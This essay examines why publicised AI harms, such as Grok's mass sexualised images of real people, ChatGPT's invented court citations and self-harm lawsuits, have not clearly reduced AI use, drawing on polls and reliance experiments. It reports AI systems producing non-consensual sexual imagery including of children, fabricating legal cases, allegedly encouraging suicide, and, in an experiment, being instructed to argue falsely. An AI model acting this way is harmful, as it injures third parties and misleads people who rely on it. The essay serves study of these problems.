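# Why visible harms from AI may fail to reduce reliance on it

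## How is visible harm supposed to correct reliance?

A common expectation is that people use a product less once its harms become public, and that losing customers pushes the maker to improve it. This sometimes happens within weeks, but often it does not happen at all, and economists, psychologists, sociologists and historians have each offered reasons. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, although about six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The share using chatbots was a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026).

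Reliance means acting on a technology's output or building activities around it. Someone who sends a client a chatbot-drafted email is relying on the chatbot, and so is a firm that reorganises its help desk around one. Trust is the belief that the technology will perform well or that its maker will behave well. Human-factors researchers have long treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

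Trust and reliance do differ in practice. In think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students credited human instructors and teaching assistants with more expertise than AI systems, yet relied on the AI more, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health information, cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affected how much people relied on AI but not how much they trusted it. So a scandal can lower trust without changing reliance. The same paper warns that lower trust may lead people to avoid a system altogether, without making them any better at deciding when to use it. Researchers usually want good calibration, a match between how much people rely on a system and how accurate it is.

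How much people rely on a system also doesn't show whether they are right to rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may put high trust in a system that happens to agree with them, fail to assess its advice, and so accept both correct and incorrect suggestions.

Visible harm is harm that the public knows about, or that the user has experienced and could recognise. Third-party harm falls on someone other than the person who chooses to use the product. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an employer's screening software is a third party, and on this definition so is an employee who has to work with software that a manager picked. Some cases are hard to classify. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) repeats a question raised by two legal scholars, Goldberg and Zipursky, about whether non-smokers are third parties when a relative's smoking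 exposes them at home.

User feedback is anything users do that a developer can observe and learn from, including ratings, continued use, quitting, complaints and public protest. A correction signal is information that reliably leads a developer or regulator to reduce a harm. Much user feedback never becomes a correction signal, and correction signals can also come from sources other than users, such as accident investigations.

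### The chain from harm to repair

For harm to correct reliance through users' own choices, and then to correct the product, a whole series of things has to happen:

1. The product causes harm.
2. Someone notices the harm.
3. That person attributes it to the product.
4. They expect it to happen again.
5. They find that it outweighs the product's benefit, compared with the alternatives.
6. They change their behaviour.
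7. The developer sees the change.
8. The developer reads the change correctly.
9. The developer fixes the cause.

The best-known economic argument for this mechanism is that manufacturers make products safer to win sales. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and saves the buyer $100 in expected accident losses. Buyers who understand this will pay for the guard, so the manufacturer fits it without a court order. If buyers were perfectly informed, manufacturers would take every precaution worth more than it costs. Polinsky and Shavell accept that buyers are not perfectly informed, but they think buyers judge the risks of many widely sold products fairly well, because journalists and regulators have strong reasons to look for problems that affect tens of thousands of people.

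By that reasoning, market pressure should work well on chatbots, which have an enormous audience. But Polinsky and Shavell also say that sales may fall only a little, or not at all, when losses are small, rare, hard to trace to the product, delayed by years, or concealed. Their article argues against product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries to their customers, and it relies on market pressure being strong, so exceptions that weaken their own argument deserve some weight. Several of these exceptions plausibly apply to AI, where a typical harm may be a slightly wrong answer that somebody acts on months later.

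AI developers have their own version of the idea. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out a principle of "iterative deployment", in which the company releases systems step by step and learns from how people use the current one to make the next one safe. A reader discussing *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a passage from OpenAI's principles that describes gradual release as a source of "valuable feedback on their risks and benefits". Gradual release also has other purposes, such as giving society time to adapt. This version does not depend on users leaving, because a developer can study misuse directly, but the developer must still be able to observe the harm, interpret it properly and act on it.

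### Where the chain breaks

Sociologists of law faced a similar problem decades ago, when they asked why so few injuries lead to legal disputes. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the path from injury to dispute into naming (recognising that an experience was injurious), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). Only a small fraction of injurious experiences become disputes, and most of the others drop out early in this process. People do not see the experience as an injury, or they blame nobody for it, or they complain to friends and family but never to whoever is responsible.

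Noticing the harm may matter most. Felstiner and his co-authors imagine people living downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom have cancer from the radiation and do not know that they are ill. They also describe shipyard workers who took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only once the workers stopped doing so. A chatbot user who accepts a wrong answer and never checks it is in a similar but milder position.

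People can blame the wrong thing for a harm. A person who follows poor advice from a chatbot and loses money may blame the market or themselves. People can also blame a product that was not at fault. Polinsky and Shavell report that Audi's US sales fell by 69% after stories in the 1980s about cars accelerating on their own. The newspaper report they cite for the figure was about a US study that attributed the problem to the drivers. Many users changed their behaviour, though there may have been no mechanical fault for the company to fix.

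Someone who notices a harm and correctly identifies its cause may still not expect it to happen again. This is especially likely with software, because the version that gave the bad advice may no longer exist and the company may have announced a fix. Someone who reads about the harm in the news may instead decide that the victim was careless and that a sensible person is safe. Any of these beliefs can be right, but people who hold them keep using the software either way, so an observer can't tell from continued use whether the belief is well founded.

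A user who decides that the product is not worth the risk may still have to use it, because an employer requires it or nothing else does the job. And when users do change their behaviour, the developer may not see it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots in real conversations, notes that conversation records show what people say next but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions. For example, two users might read the same wrong answer about a medicine and close the window. Their records would be identical even if one then rang a pharmacist and the other took the medicine.

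A developer that notices a change still has to interpret it. Use might fall because of a safety scandal, a price rise or the end of the school term, and it might hold steady because customers are satisfied or because they have nothing better. If the developer misreads ratings and uses them to train its next model, it can build the mistake into that model. Even a developer that understands the problem may find it cheaper to reassure customers than to remove the cause.

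### Exit and voice

Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the standard account of how customers' behaviour influences a firm. When a product gets worse, a customer can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Economists had mostly studied exit and, as *Taking Voice Seriously* recounts, assumed that a customer who did not switch suppliers could only be "dumbly faithful". Hirschman disagreed, giving the example of buyers worried about unsafe cars, who could join together and press manufacturers to build safer ones. Loyalty is whatever attachment keeps people from leaving and so gives voice a chance to work.

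A firm that loses a sale learns that something is wrong but not what, whereas a customer who complains usually names the fault. But complaining takes time, effort and sometimes money. In a later essay that reuses the book's title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman explained that he had underrated voice by treating it as costly and exit as generally costless, except where loyalty was present. He argued that in some situations people get something out of speaking up, so the supposed cost becomes a benefit.

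Hirschman also argued that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, though they would have complained most effectively. In his example, a public school declines and there is a good private school nearby. The parents who move their children are likely to be the ones who would otherwise have organised the others and confronted the head, so the school loses most of its critics. Easy exit can therefore weaken voice, and a firm or school that can survive the departures may go on getting worse. Hirschman still thought exit could help, and that a firm was best placed to recover when it had both alert customers, whose reactions warn it, and inert ones, whose continued buying gives it the time and money to respond.

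Some evidence suggests that voice is more common where exit is harder. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, modelled complaining as part of a continuing relationship between a firm and its customers. In their model, voice is more likely in concentrated markets, where a few firms do most of the business. They tested the model on tweets to major US airlines and found that people tweeted more when service got worse. But tweets are public and take little effort, so the result may not carry over to complaints that only the company sees.

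A user who has built nothing around a particular chatbot can leave it by opening a different website. If Hirschman is right, the users who check answers most carefully may be the first to leave, and the developer then learns from the people least likely to notice a mistake. Some of the most wary people never start using the product. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, majorities of non-users gave privacy and possible inaccuracy among their reasons for staying away, and people who have never used a product don't rate it or cancel a subscription.

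Third parties cannot exit, because they are not customers. Polinsky and Shavell's examples are fishermen after an oil spill and homeowners near an exploding chemical factory. They conclude that market forces do not penalise a firm for such harm, and that the case for legal liability is stronger here than for injuries to customers. Third parties can use only voice, and the company they direct it at earns nothing from them.

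### An invented example

Suppose an AI tool is worth 10 a week to its user, in any currency, and the next best option is worth 5 and carries no risk. The tool occasionally fails badly, which costs the user 200. If the user perceives a 1% risk of failure each week, the expected loss is 2 and the tool's net value is 8. Then a scandal doubles the perceived risk.

| Perceived weekly risk | Expected loss | Net value of the tool | Decision |
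|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (before the scandal) | 2 | 8 | Stay |
| 2% (after the scandal) | 4 | 6 | Stay |
| 2.5% | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| 3% | 6 | 4 | Leave |

The user stays because the tool's expected value, 6, is still higher than the alternative's, 5. In general, if *B* is the tool's benefit, *A* the value of the alternative and *L* the loss from a failure, the user leaves only when the perceived risk exceeds (*B* − *A*) / *L*, which here is 5/200, or 2.5%. A user who gives a possible loss of 200 more weight than its expected value would leave at a lower perceived risk. If the scandal makes the alternative look equally risky, the user gains nothing by switching, and gives up both tools only when the perceived risk exceeds 5%.

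The user kept using the tool but still learned from the news. They believed it and doubled their estimate of the risk, which shrank the tool's advantage over the alternative from 3 to 1. A count of weekly users doesn't show this change. The user may also have become more careful. If checking the output reduces the tool's value by 1 a week but brings the risk back down to 1%, the tool is worth 7 with checking and 6 without. Someone else, whose next best option is worth 7, would leave once the perceived risk passed 1.5%, so the same scandal would drive that person away. The number of people who quit therefore depends heavily on how many were already close to leaving, and is a poor measure of how serious the harm is.

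If the loss of 200 falls on a stranger instead, the tool is worth 10 to its user at any level of risk, so a purely self-interested user never switches. A user who counts a stranger's loss at a tenth of their own switches only when the risk is above 25%. If everyone's losses count equally, switching is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 2.5%.

When the user bears the loss, staying after the scandal is reasonable, and a campaign that frightened this user into leaving would leave them worse off by 1 a week. But that is true only if they estimate the risk about right, and personal experience is a slow way to check. If the true risk were 3% a week, and each week were independent of the last, about one user in five would go a whole year without a failure. Such a user could easily keep believing that the risk was 1%, and would stay with a tool that was worse for them than the alternative.

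## Has AI use fallen after visible harms?

Most US surveys show AI use rising through 2025 and into the summer of 2026, despite a scandal over sexualised images, a consumer boycott and a series of lawsuits. One survey, which polled largely the same people twice, found that use fell during 2026. Trust in AI started low and changed little, although several pollsters found that more people expected harm from it.

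### What the surveys found

Gottfried and colleagues at Pew surveyed 5,119 adults on 17–23 February 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on phone interviews with 1,397 adults on 19–23 March. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a Chicago research institute, surveyed 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* draws on a survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August. Its online panel was not a random sample, so the levels it reports deserve less weight than Pew's. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) continues a yearly series run with Bentley University.

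| Survey | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Use AI chatbots | 33% (Aug 2024) | 49% (Feb 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | Have used AI to research a topic | 37% (Apr 2025) | 51% (Mar 2026) |
| Rutgers University | Have used at least one major AI tool | 50% (Nov 2024) | 72% (Jul–Aug 2026) |
| AP-NORC | Use chatbots daily | 6% (2024) | 11% (Jul–Aug 2026) |
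| Gottfried and colleagues | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (Aug 2024) | 59% (Feb 2026) |
| Gallup | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (Apr 2025) | 55% (Mar 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |

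Pew asked in 2024 whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, but in 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one. Somebody who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would count as a user in the 2024 survey but probably not in the 2026 one, so the change in wording may hide some of the growth. Some of the growth may also come from greater awareness of chatbots and have little to do with how people weigh harms. The share of adults who had heard nothing at all about chatbots fell from 28% to 13% between the two surveys.

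Estimates of AI use also vary between pollsters. Pew found that about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, more than twice AP-NORC's figure, perhaps because the AP-NORC survey was mainly about where people get information. Comparing one pollster's results over time is safer than comparing different pollsters.

### Is trust falling?

The Decoder, a technology news site, correctly called the trust figures in the Quinnipiac poll "virtually unchanged", although it headlined its report *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. In trend tables from Quinnipiac University (2026), the share who thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time went from 22% to 21%, and the share who said "hardly ever" went from 24% to 27%. Both changes are within the poll's margin of error of 3.3 points.

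Gallup's series supports the headline better, but only modestly. Trust in businesses' use of AI fell by four points in a year and was still higher than in 2023 and 2024. The fall was much steeper among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%. AP-NORC found that confidence in AI-generated information had improved somewhat since 2024, though about half of adults still had little or none. In the Rutgers survey, confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46% overall because a fall from 56% to 44% among Democrats offset a rise from 45% to 56% among Republicans. A chatbot scandal would presumably have moved both groups in the same direction, so neither shift looks much like a response to one.

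Expectations of harm did rise in the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls. Quinnipiac's 11-point increase came partly from people forming an opinion, since the share who gave no answer fell by seven points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by four. Gallup's 39% is lower than Quinnipiac's 55%, but Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal harm and good, and 52% did. Gallup had recorded 40% in 2023, so its latest figure is back near that level after two years of lower readings.

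Someone can expect AI to do harm in general and still find it useful. Among the chatbot users in the Pew survey, 61% said chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. Some people may also use AI because they have to. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required it. Still, people who trust AI more tend to use it more. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, compared with 20% of those who never used it. NORC suggested that trust and use reinforce each other, but its survey measured trust only once, in November 2025, so it can't show whether using AI made people trust it or whether people who already trusted it were more likely to start using it.

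All these polls measure use, which is broader than reliance. A Morning Consult poll comes closer to reliance as defined here. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), more than a quarter of the 1,501 adults surveyed in late May 2026 had, in the past week, acted on an AI answer without checking it. Two months earlier, Quinnipiac found that only 21% thought they could trust AI's information most of the time or more. The samples differ, but the figures suggest that some people act on answers from a source they don't generally trust.

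### A survey that found less use

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adults how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. It surveyed 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 taking part both times. The share answering "almost every day" fell from 22% to 16%, and the share answering "never" rose from 16% to 21% (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

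The centre did not include this question in its table of tested changes, but a rough calculation from the sampling information it published suggests that both shifts are larger than chance alone would usually produce. School holidays could explain part of the fall but are unlikely to explain all of it, because the share of people aged 65 and over who had not used AI in the past month also rose, from 25% to 34%.

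Visible harm may be a cause, but the same survey gives little support for it. The share of respondents expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) describes as statistically unchanged. If bad news had driven people away, opinions of AI would probably have worsened too.

Other polls found no such drop. SurveyMonkey's *AI Sentiment study* (2026) put daily or weekly use at 40% of adults in the third quarter of 2026, up from 38% in the previous quarter and 31% a year earlier. AP-NORC's summer figure for daily use was also higher than its 2024 figure, though a two-year comparison could easily miss a dip in the last few months. Given the Annenberg result, use may not have risen steadily throughout 2026, but the other polls give reason to doubt that a general decline had begun.

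### Grok's images of real people

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has an account on his social network, X. In late December 2025, users began asking that account to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

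Estimates of how many of the images were sexualised depend on the definition and the sample. Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They cautiously estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% of the total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised. Its definition covered men and children as well as women, and included people in underwear or swimwear. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated that there were more than 23,000 overall. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images in a slightly earlier sample.

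Use of Grok grew while it was generating sexualized images, one of the most visible AI harms. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cited estimates from the analytics firm Apptopia that Grok's US market share rose from 14% in December 2025 to 17.8% in January 2026. Its share had already been growing by about 1.1 percentage points a month, from 1.9% at the start of 2025, but January's gain of 3.8 points was well above that trend. An analyst quoted by Reuters thought X's heavy promotion of Grok was the main reason. The images may also have attracted users, but the market-share figures don't show how much each contributed.

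The people in the pictures were third parties, so they could complain but could not reduce Grok's use by leaving. Some users were there because of the feature that harmed these people. On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and about a week later it barred pictures of real people in revealing clothing. By then, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations. In April SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of official inquiries, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

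Downloads of the Grok app later fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to estimates from the analytics firm AppMagic. Social Media Today, which reported the estimates, linked the drop to the restrictions. That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The January restrictions applied to Grok's account on X and not to its separate app or website, and Reuters found that the chatbot would still make such images in February. Some people may have downloaded the app because the X account had stopped making the images.

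Downloads also exaggerate the loss, because they don't measure how many existing users leave. Barchart (2026) cites data from another analytics firm, Sensor Tower, showing that Grok's monthly users fell by only 5% in the second quarter. *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (Aaj News, 2026) reports Similarweb estimates that daily mobile users fell from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April, which was still 83.5% more than a year earlier. Anthropic's chatbot Claude and Google's Gemini were growing quickly in the same weeks, so some people may simply have preferred a rival. If disgust at the images had been the main reason for leaving, the losses should have begun in January, when the images were widespread on X.

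### The QuitGPT boycott

Users reacted much faster to a deal that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced on 27 February 2026. OpenAI would supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems in place of Anthropic, which had refused similar terms over concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. ChatGPT had not malfunctioned or injured anyone, so the boycott shows how users respond to conduct they object to, but is weaker evidence of how they respond to a harmful product.

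On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from the previous day. According to Sensor Tower figures reposted by mr-branding (2026), uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March were 200% above the average for the previous 30 days. One-star reviews in Apple's app store rose by 775% on the Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* reported that US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that day while Claude's rose by 51%, and that Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time.

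These percentages don't show how many people left. Suppose one user in a thousand removes the app on an ordinary day. An increase of 295% would make that about four in a thousand, and almost everyone would still have the app. Removing the app also doesn't close an account, so a person could delete ChatGPT from their phone in protest and still use it in a browser at work.

ChatGPT appears to have lost only a small share of its users worldwide. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* put its daily mobile users at 250.5 million after the protest began, and Aaj News reported a Similarweb average of 244.9 million for April. The two counts may use different methods, so the difference of about 2% is weak evidence of a decline. Claude's daily mobile users grew by 7 million, from 16 million in March to 23 million in April. Even if all of them had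 come from ChatGPT, which is very unlikely, they would have been less than 3% of its users.

None of these counts follows individual people. A flat total could mean that few users left, that many left and came back, or that new users replaced those who left, and the published figures don't show which happened. ChatGPT's US share was also falling before the boycott, from 80.9% in January 2025 to 52.9% in January 2026, according to Apptopia. Fortune (2026) reported that its web traffic fell by 5.59% in December and partly recovered in January. Any fall in ChatGPT's share after February would therefore need to be compared with its earlier decline.

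The people who switched from ChatGPT to Claude kept using AI. They gave up little, because Claude does most of what ChatGPT does, whereas giving up chatbots altogether would have meant losing the benefit of using them. This kind of boycott can punish one company without reducing anyone's reliance on AI, and it would not show up in answers to a survey question about whether people use chatbots.

Switching may matter a good deal to the companies. Users who switched and said why combined what Hirschman called exit and voice, and OpenAI almost certainly knew the reason for its weekend of one-star reviews. But switching protects users only if the rival is better on the issue that made them leave. Those who left ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal could compare the two companies' public positions. It would have been much harder to compare how often the chatbots gave wrong answers, so users worried about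 errors might have switched to another unreliable chatbot.

### Invented citations and the self-harm lawsuits

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, made news around the world. One of the lawyers said he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases, an excuse that was much weaker for other lawyers after the publicity. Yet by the end of 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher based in Paris, had recorded more than 500 court decisions involving AI-invented material in his public database.

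The database shows that publicity and fines did not stop people from filing fake citations, but it can't show whether lawyers became more careful. It includes people who represented themselves and may never have heard of the New York case. Over the same years, more lawyers began using AI, and judges and opponents learned to look for fake citations, so the count could rise even if the share of AI-assisted filings with a fake citation fell. Lawyers could also respond sensibly without giving up AI, by drafting with a chatbot and looking up every case before filing. Those who do so never appear in the database. The lawyers who do appear trusted the output more than they should have, and a count of AI users would not distinguish them from their careful colleagues.

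The lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm concern far graver losses. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Seven more suits against the company followed in November, and others in 2026. In Pew surveys, 34% of adults said in early 2025 that they had used ChatGPT, and 44% said in February 2026 that they used it, so the first months of publicity did not prevent substantial growth. One in ten adults in the 2026 survey said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

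These figures are a poor measure of how the lawsuits affected the people most at risk. Pew's survey covers only adults, and some of the best-known cases involve teenagers. Parents may have taken a chatbot away from a child but kept using one at work, and a distressed person may have stopped confiding in ChatGPT but still used it for recipes. Such changes would matter more than a fall in total users, but they wouldn't alter the number of adults counted as users.

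### What growth in use can hide

A product can grow while losing many of its users. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (2026) reports that Grok's worldwide daily use rose by 56% in the first quarter of 2026, while 36% of its US users stopped using it. The share of users leaving was higher before the scandal, at 45% in the second quarter of 2025, so the 36% figure isn't evidence that the images drove people away. But with so many users coming and going, thousands could have left over the images without anyone noticing it in the total.

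AI use can also grow because existing users turn to it more often. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that the share of voters using AI daily rose from 11% to 18% in a year, while the shares who rarely or never used it hardly changed. Rising use therefore doesn't necessarily mean that wary people changed their minds.

People who continue using AI may become more selective about what they use it for. In the Rutgers survey, 27% of adults used AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Those answers concern what people would allow, and the survey did not measure whether they check AI's work in their own lives. Still, a question about daily use can miss a response to risk, because someone who stops asking a chatbot about medicines but keeps using it every day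 to draft emails would give the same answer as before.

AI products also improve, so a person who stopped trusting a chatbot's medical answers in 2023 might reasonably try a much better model in 2026. Gallup found that between those years the share of Americans who thought AI did worse than people fell by five points for medical advice and by six for financial advice. Most of the shift was towards thinking AI was about as good as people, not better. Continued use after a scandal may therefore be partly due to users noticing improvements, as well as to users not noticing the harm.

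The hardest problem is that nobody knows how much people would have used AI without the scandals. The share of American adults using chatbots rose by 16 points between Pew's two surveys. It might have risen by 20 without the bad publicity, in which case visible harm reduced use even though use went up. Other chatbots can't serve as a comparison for Grok or ChatGPT, because they gain the users those two lose. Experiments can provide a comparison on a small scale by having only some participants see an AI fail.

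## Do people rely less on an AI after seeing it fail?

In experiments, people usually rely less on an AI once they have seen it make mistakes. But they have to find out that its answers were wrong, and in most of these experiments the researchers told them straight away. When researchers withheld the correct answers, people followed an always-wrong AI about as often as an always-right one.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

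The best-known evidence is older than today's chatbots and concerns statistical models. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies with almost 2,400 people. In three studies, participants used details from business students' applications to predict how successful the students had been. In the other two, they estimated where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Before choosing a forecaster, participants in four of the studies were split into groups that saw a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results, a human's forecasts alongside them, both or neither. In the fifth, everyone saboth. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus. In most of the studies, the human forecaster was the participant.

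The human forecasters' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and nearly twice as large for the airline passengers, so the model was the better choice every time. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same was true of those who had seen the model beat the human (83% of the people who saw both forecasters), though in one study that difference could have been chance. Dietvorst and colleagues called this preference for a worse human forecaster over a better algorithm "algorithm aversion."

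Seeing the model's mistakes lowered participants' confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, but seeing the human's larger mistakes clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one. Participants also thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. This may explain the difference, because people who expect a human to improve and a model to repeat its mistakes would have more reason to lose confidence in the model after the same error.

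Some loss of confidence was reasonable. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. People who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 15, which was still too high but much closer. Yet their choices got worse. Among participants who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. So relying less on a system after seeing it make a mistake doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

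*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports what looks like the opposite. In its six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included forecasting the popularity of songs and judging romantic attraction. The preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

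The two findings are compatible, because people may start out favouring an algorithm and turn against it after seeing it err. In the 2015 studies, participants who had not seen the model perform were also more confident in it than in the human. People may also have no strong general preference. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings were about equally divided. Many changed their minds in the algorithm's favour after learning something about it, but many others did not.

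People in the 2015 studies also had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. People can edit almost anything a chatbot writes, so they may be more forgiving than the participants in the 2015 studies.

### An AI adviser that is always wrong

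Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with chatbots. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were hard enough that people in the first experiment got only 49% right, about the same as guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each.

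The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation and others never did. The table shows the share who switched in the fifth conversation, grouped by how often the AI had been right in the first four.

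| Experiment | Fifth question | Saw correct answers? | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people) | Participant was sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 people) | Participant was sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
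| 4, AI adviser (140 people) | Participant was sure, but not always correct | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser (123 people) | Participant was sure, but not always correct | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The third experiment was the hardest test for the AI, because it had to talk people out of correct answers that they were, on average, 95% sure of. Among those who saw the correct answers, a bad record cut the AI's success rate by 46 percentage points. A rough calculation from the sample size gives a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so even the low end is a large drop of about 29 points.

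When people weren't shown the correct answers, more of them changed their minds after advice from the AI that had always been wrong than from the one that had always been right. The ten-point gap could easily be chance, because with so few people the margin of error is about 20 points either way. People probably couldn't tell the two AIs apart, although the data would also fit a small advantage for the good one. The second experiment supports the idea that they couldn't tell, because its three groups switched at almost identical rates.

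People did resist some of the false claims. In the early conversations of the third experiment, participants who never saw the correct answers switched to the AI's answer 81% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Yet those who had seen only false claims were no more sceptical of the AI by the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

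Seeing the correct answers did not stop people from overrelying on the AI either. In the first experiment, 61% followed an AI that had just been wrong four times out of four. The researchers had picked questions on which people were close to guessing, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Still, after that record, the sensible choice on a two-option question is the option the AI did not recommend. Participants had noticed the problem, and on average they rated their likelihood of following this AI's advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7.

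Much of the AI's influence came from its arguments. In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line message stating which answer was correct. Across all groups, 17% of these participants switched in the fifth round, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. A bad record also reduced the influence of the one-line messages, from 25% to 6%, but again only when people saw the correct answers.

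Unlike the AI in these experiments, real chatbots are not always wrong, and an AI told to defend a false answer may be more persuasive than one that gives a false answer by mistake. The first three experiments used students at one American university. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, so people with more at stake might have been more careful. Participants also had only five short conversations with the adviser, while someone who uses a chatbot for a year has many more chances to notice its mistakes.

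### AI advisers compared with human ones

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 adults online and had some of them act as advisers. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with an AI adviser 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. In first conversations where the adviser and the other person disagreed, the AI already persuaded 83% of people, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Because the AI was so persuasive from the start, a good record could add little to its influence.

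Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in AI, but the AI may simply have argued better. Its messages were about four times as long as those of the human advisers, who had to defend answers the researchers had assigned to them, often on subjects they knew little about. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had. About half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they switched about as often as those who guessed correctly. If people had been deferring to the adviser because they thought it was an AI, those who guessed wrong should have switched more often.

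An AI that had been right only half the time persuaded 55% of people, compared with 90% for one that had always been right. For human advisers, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This fits what Dietvorst and his co-authors found a decade earlier, that mistakes reduced people's confidence in a model more than in a person. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may think past behaviour predicts future behaviour better for an AI than for a person. They also suggest that the human advisers may have explained even correct answers so badly that a good record did not make them more persuasive.

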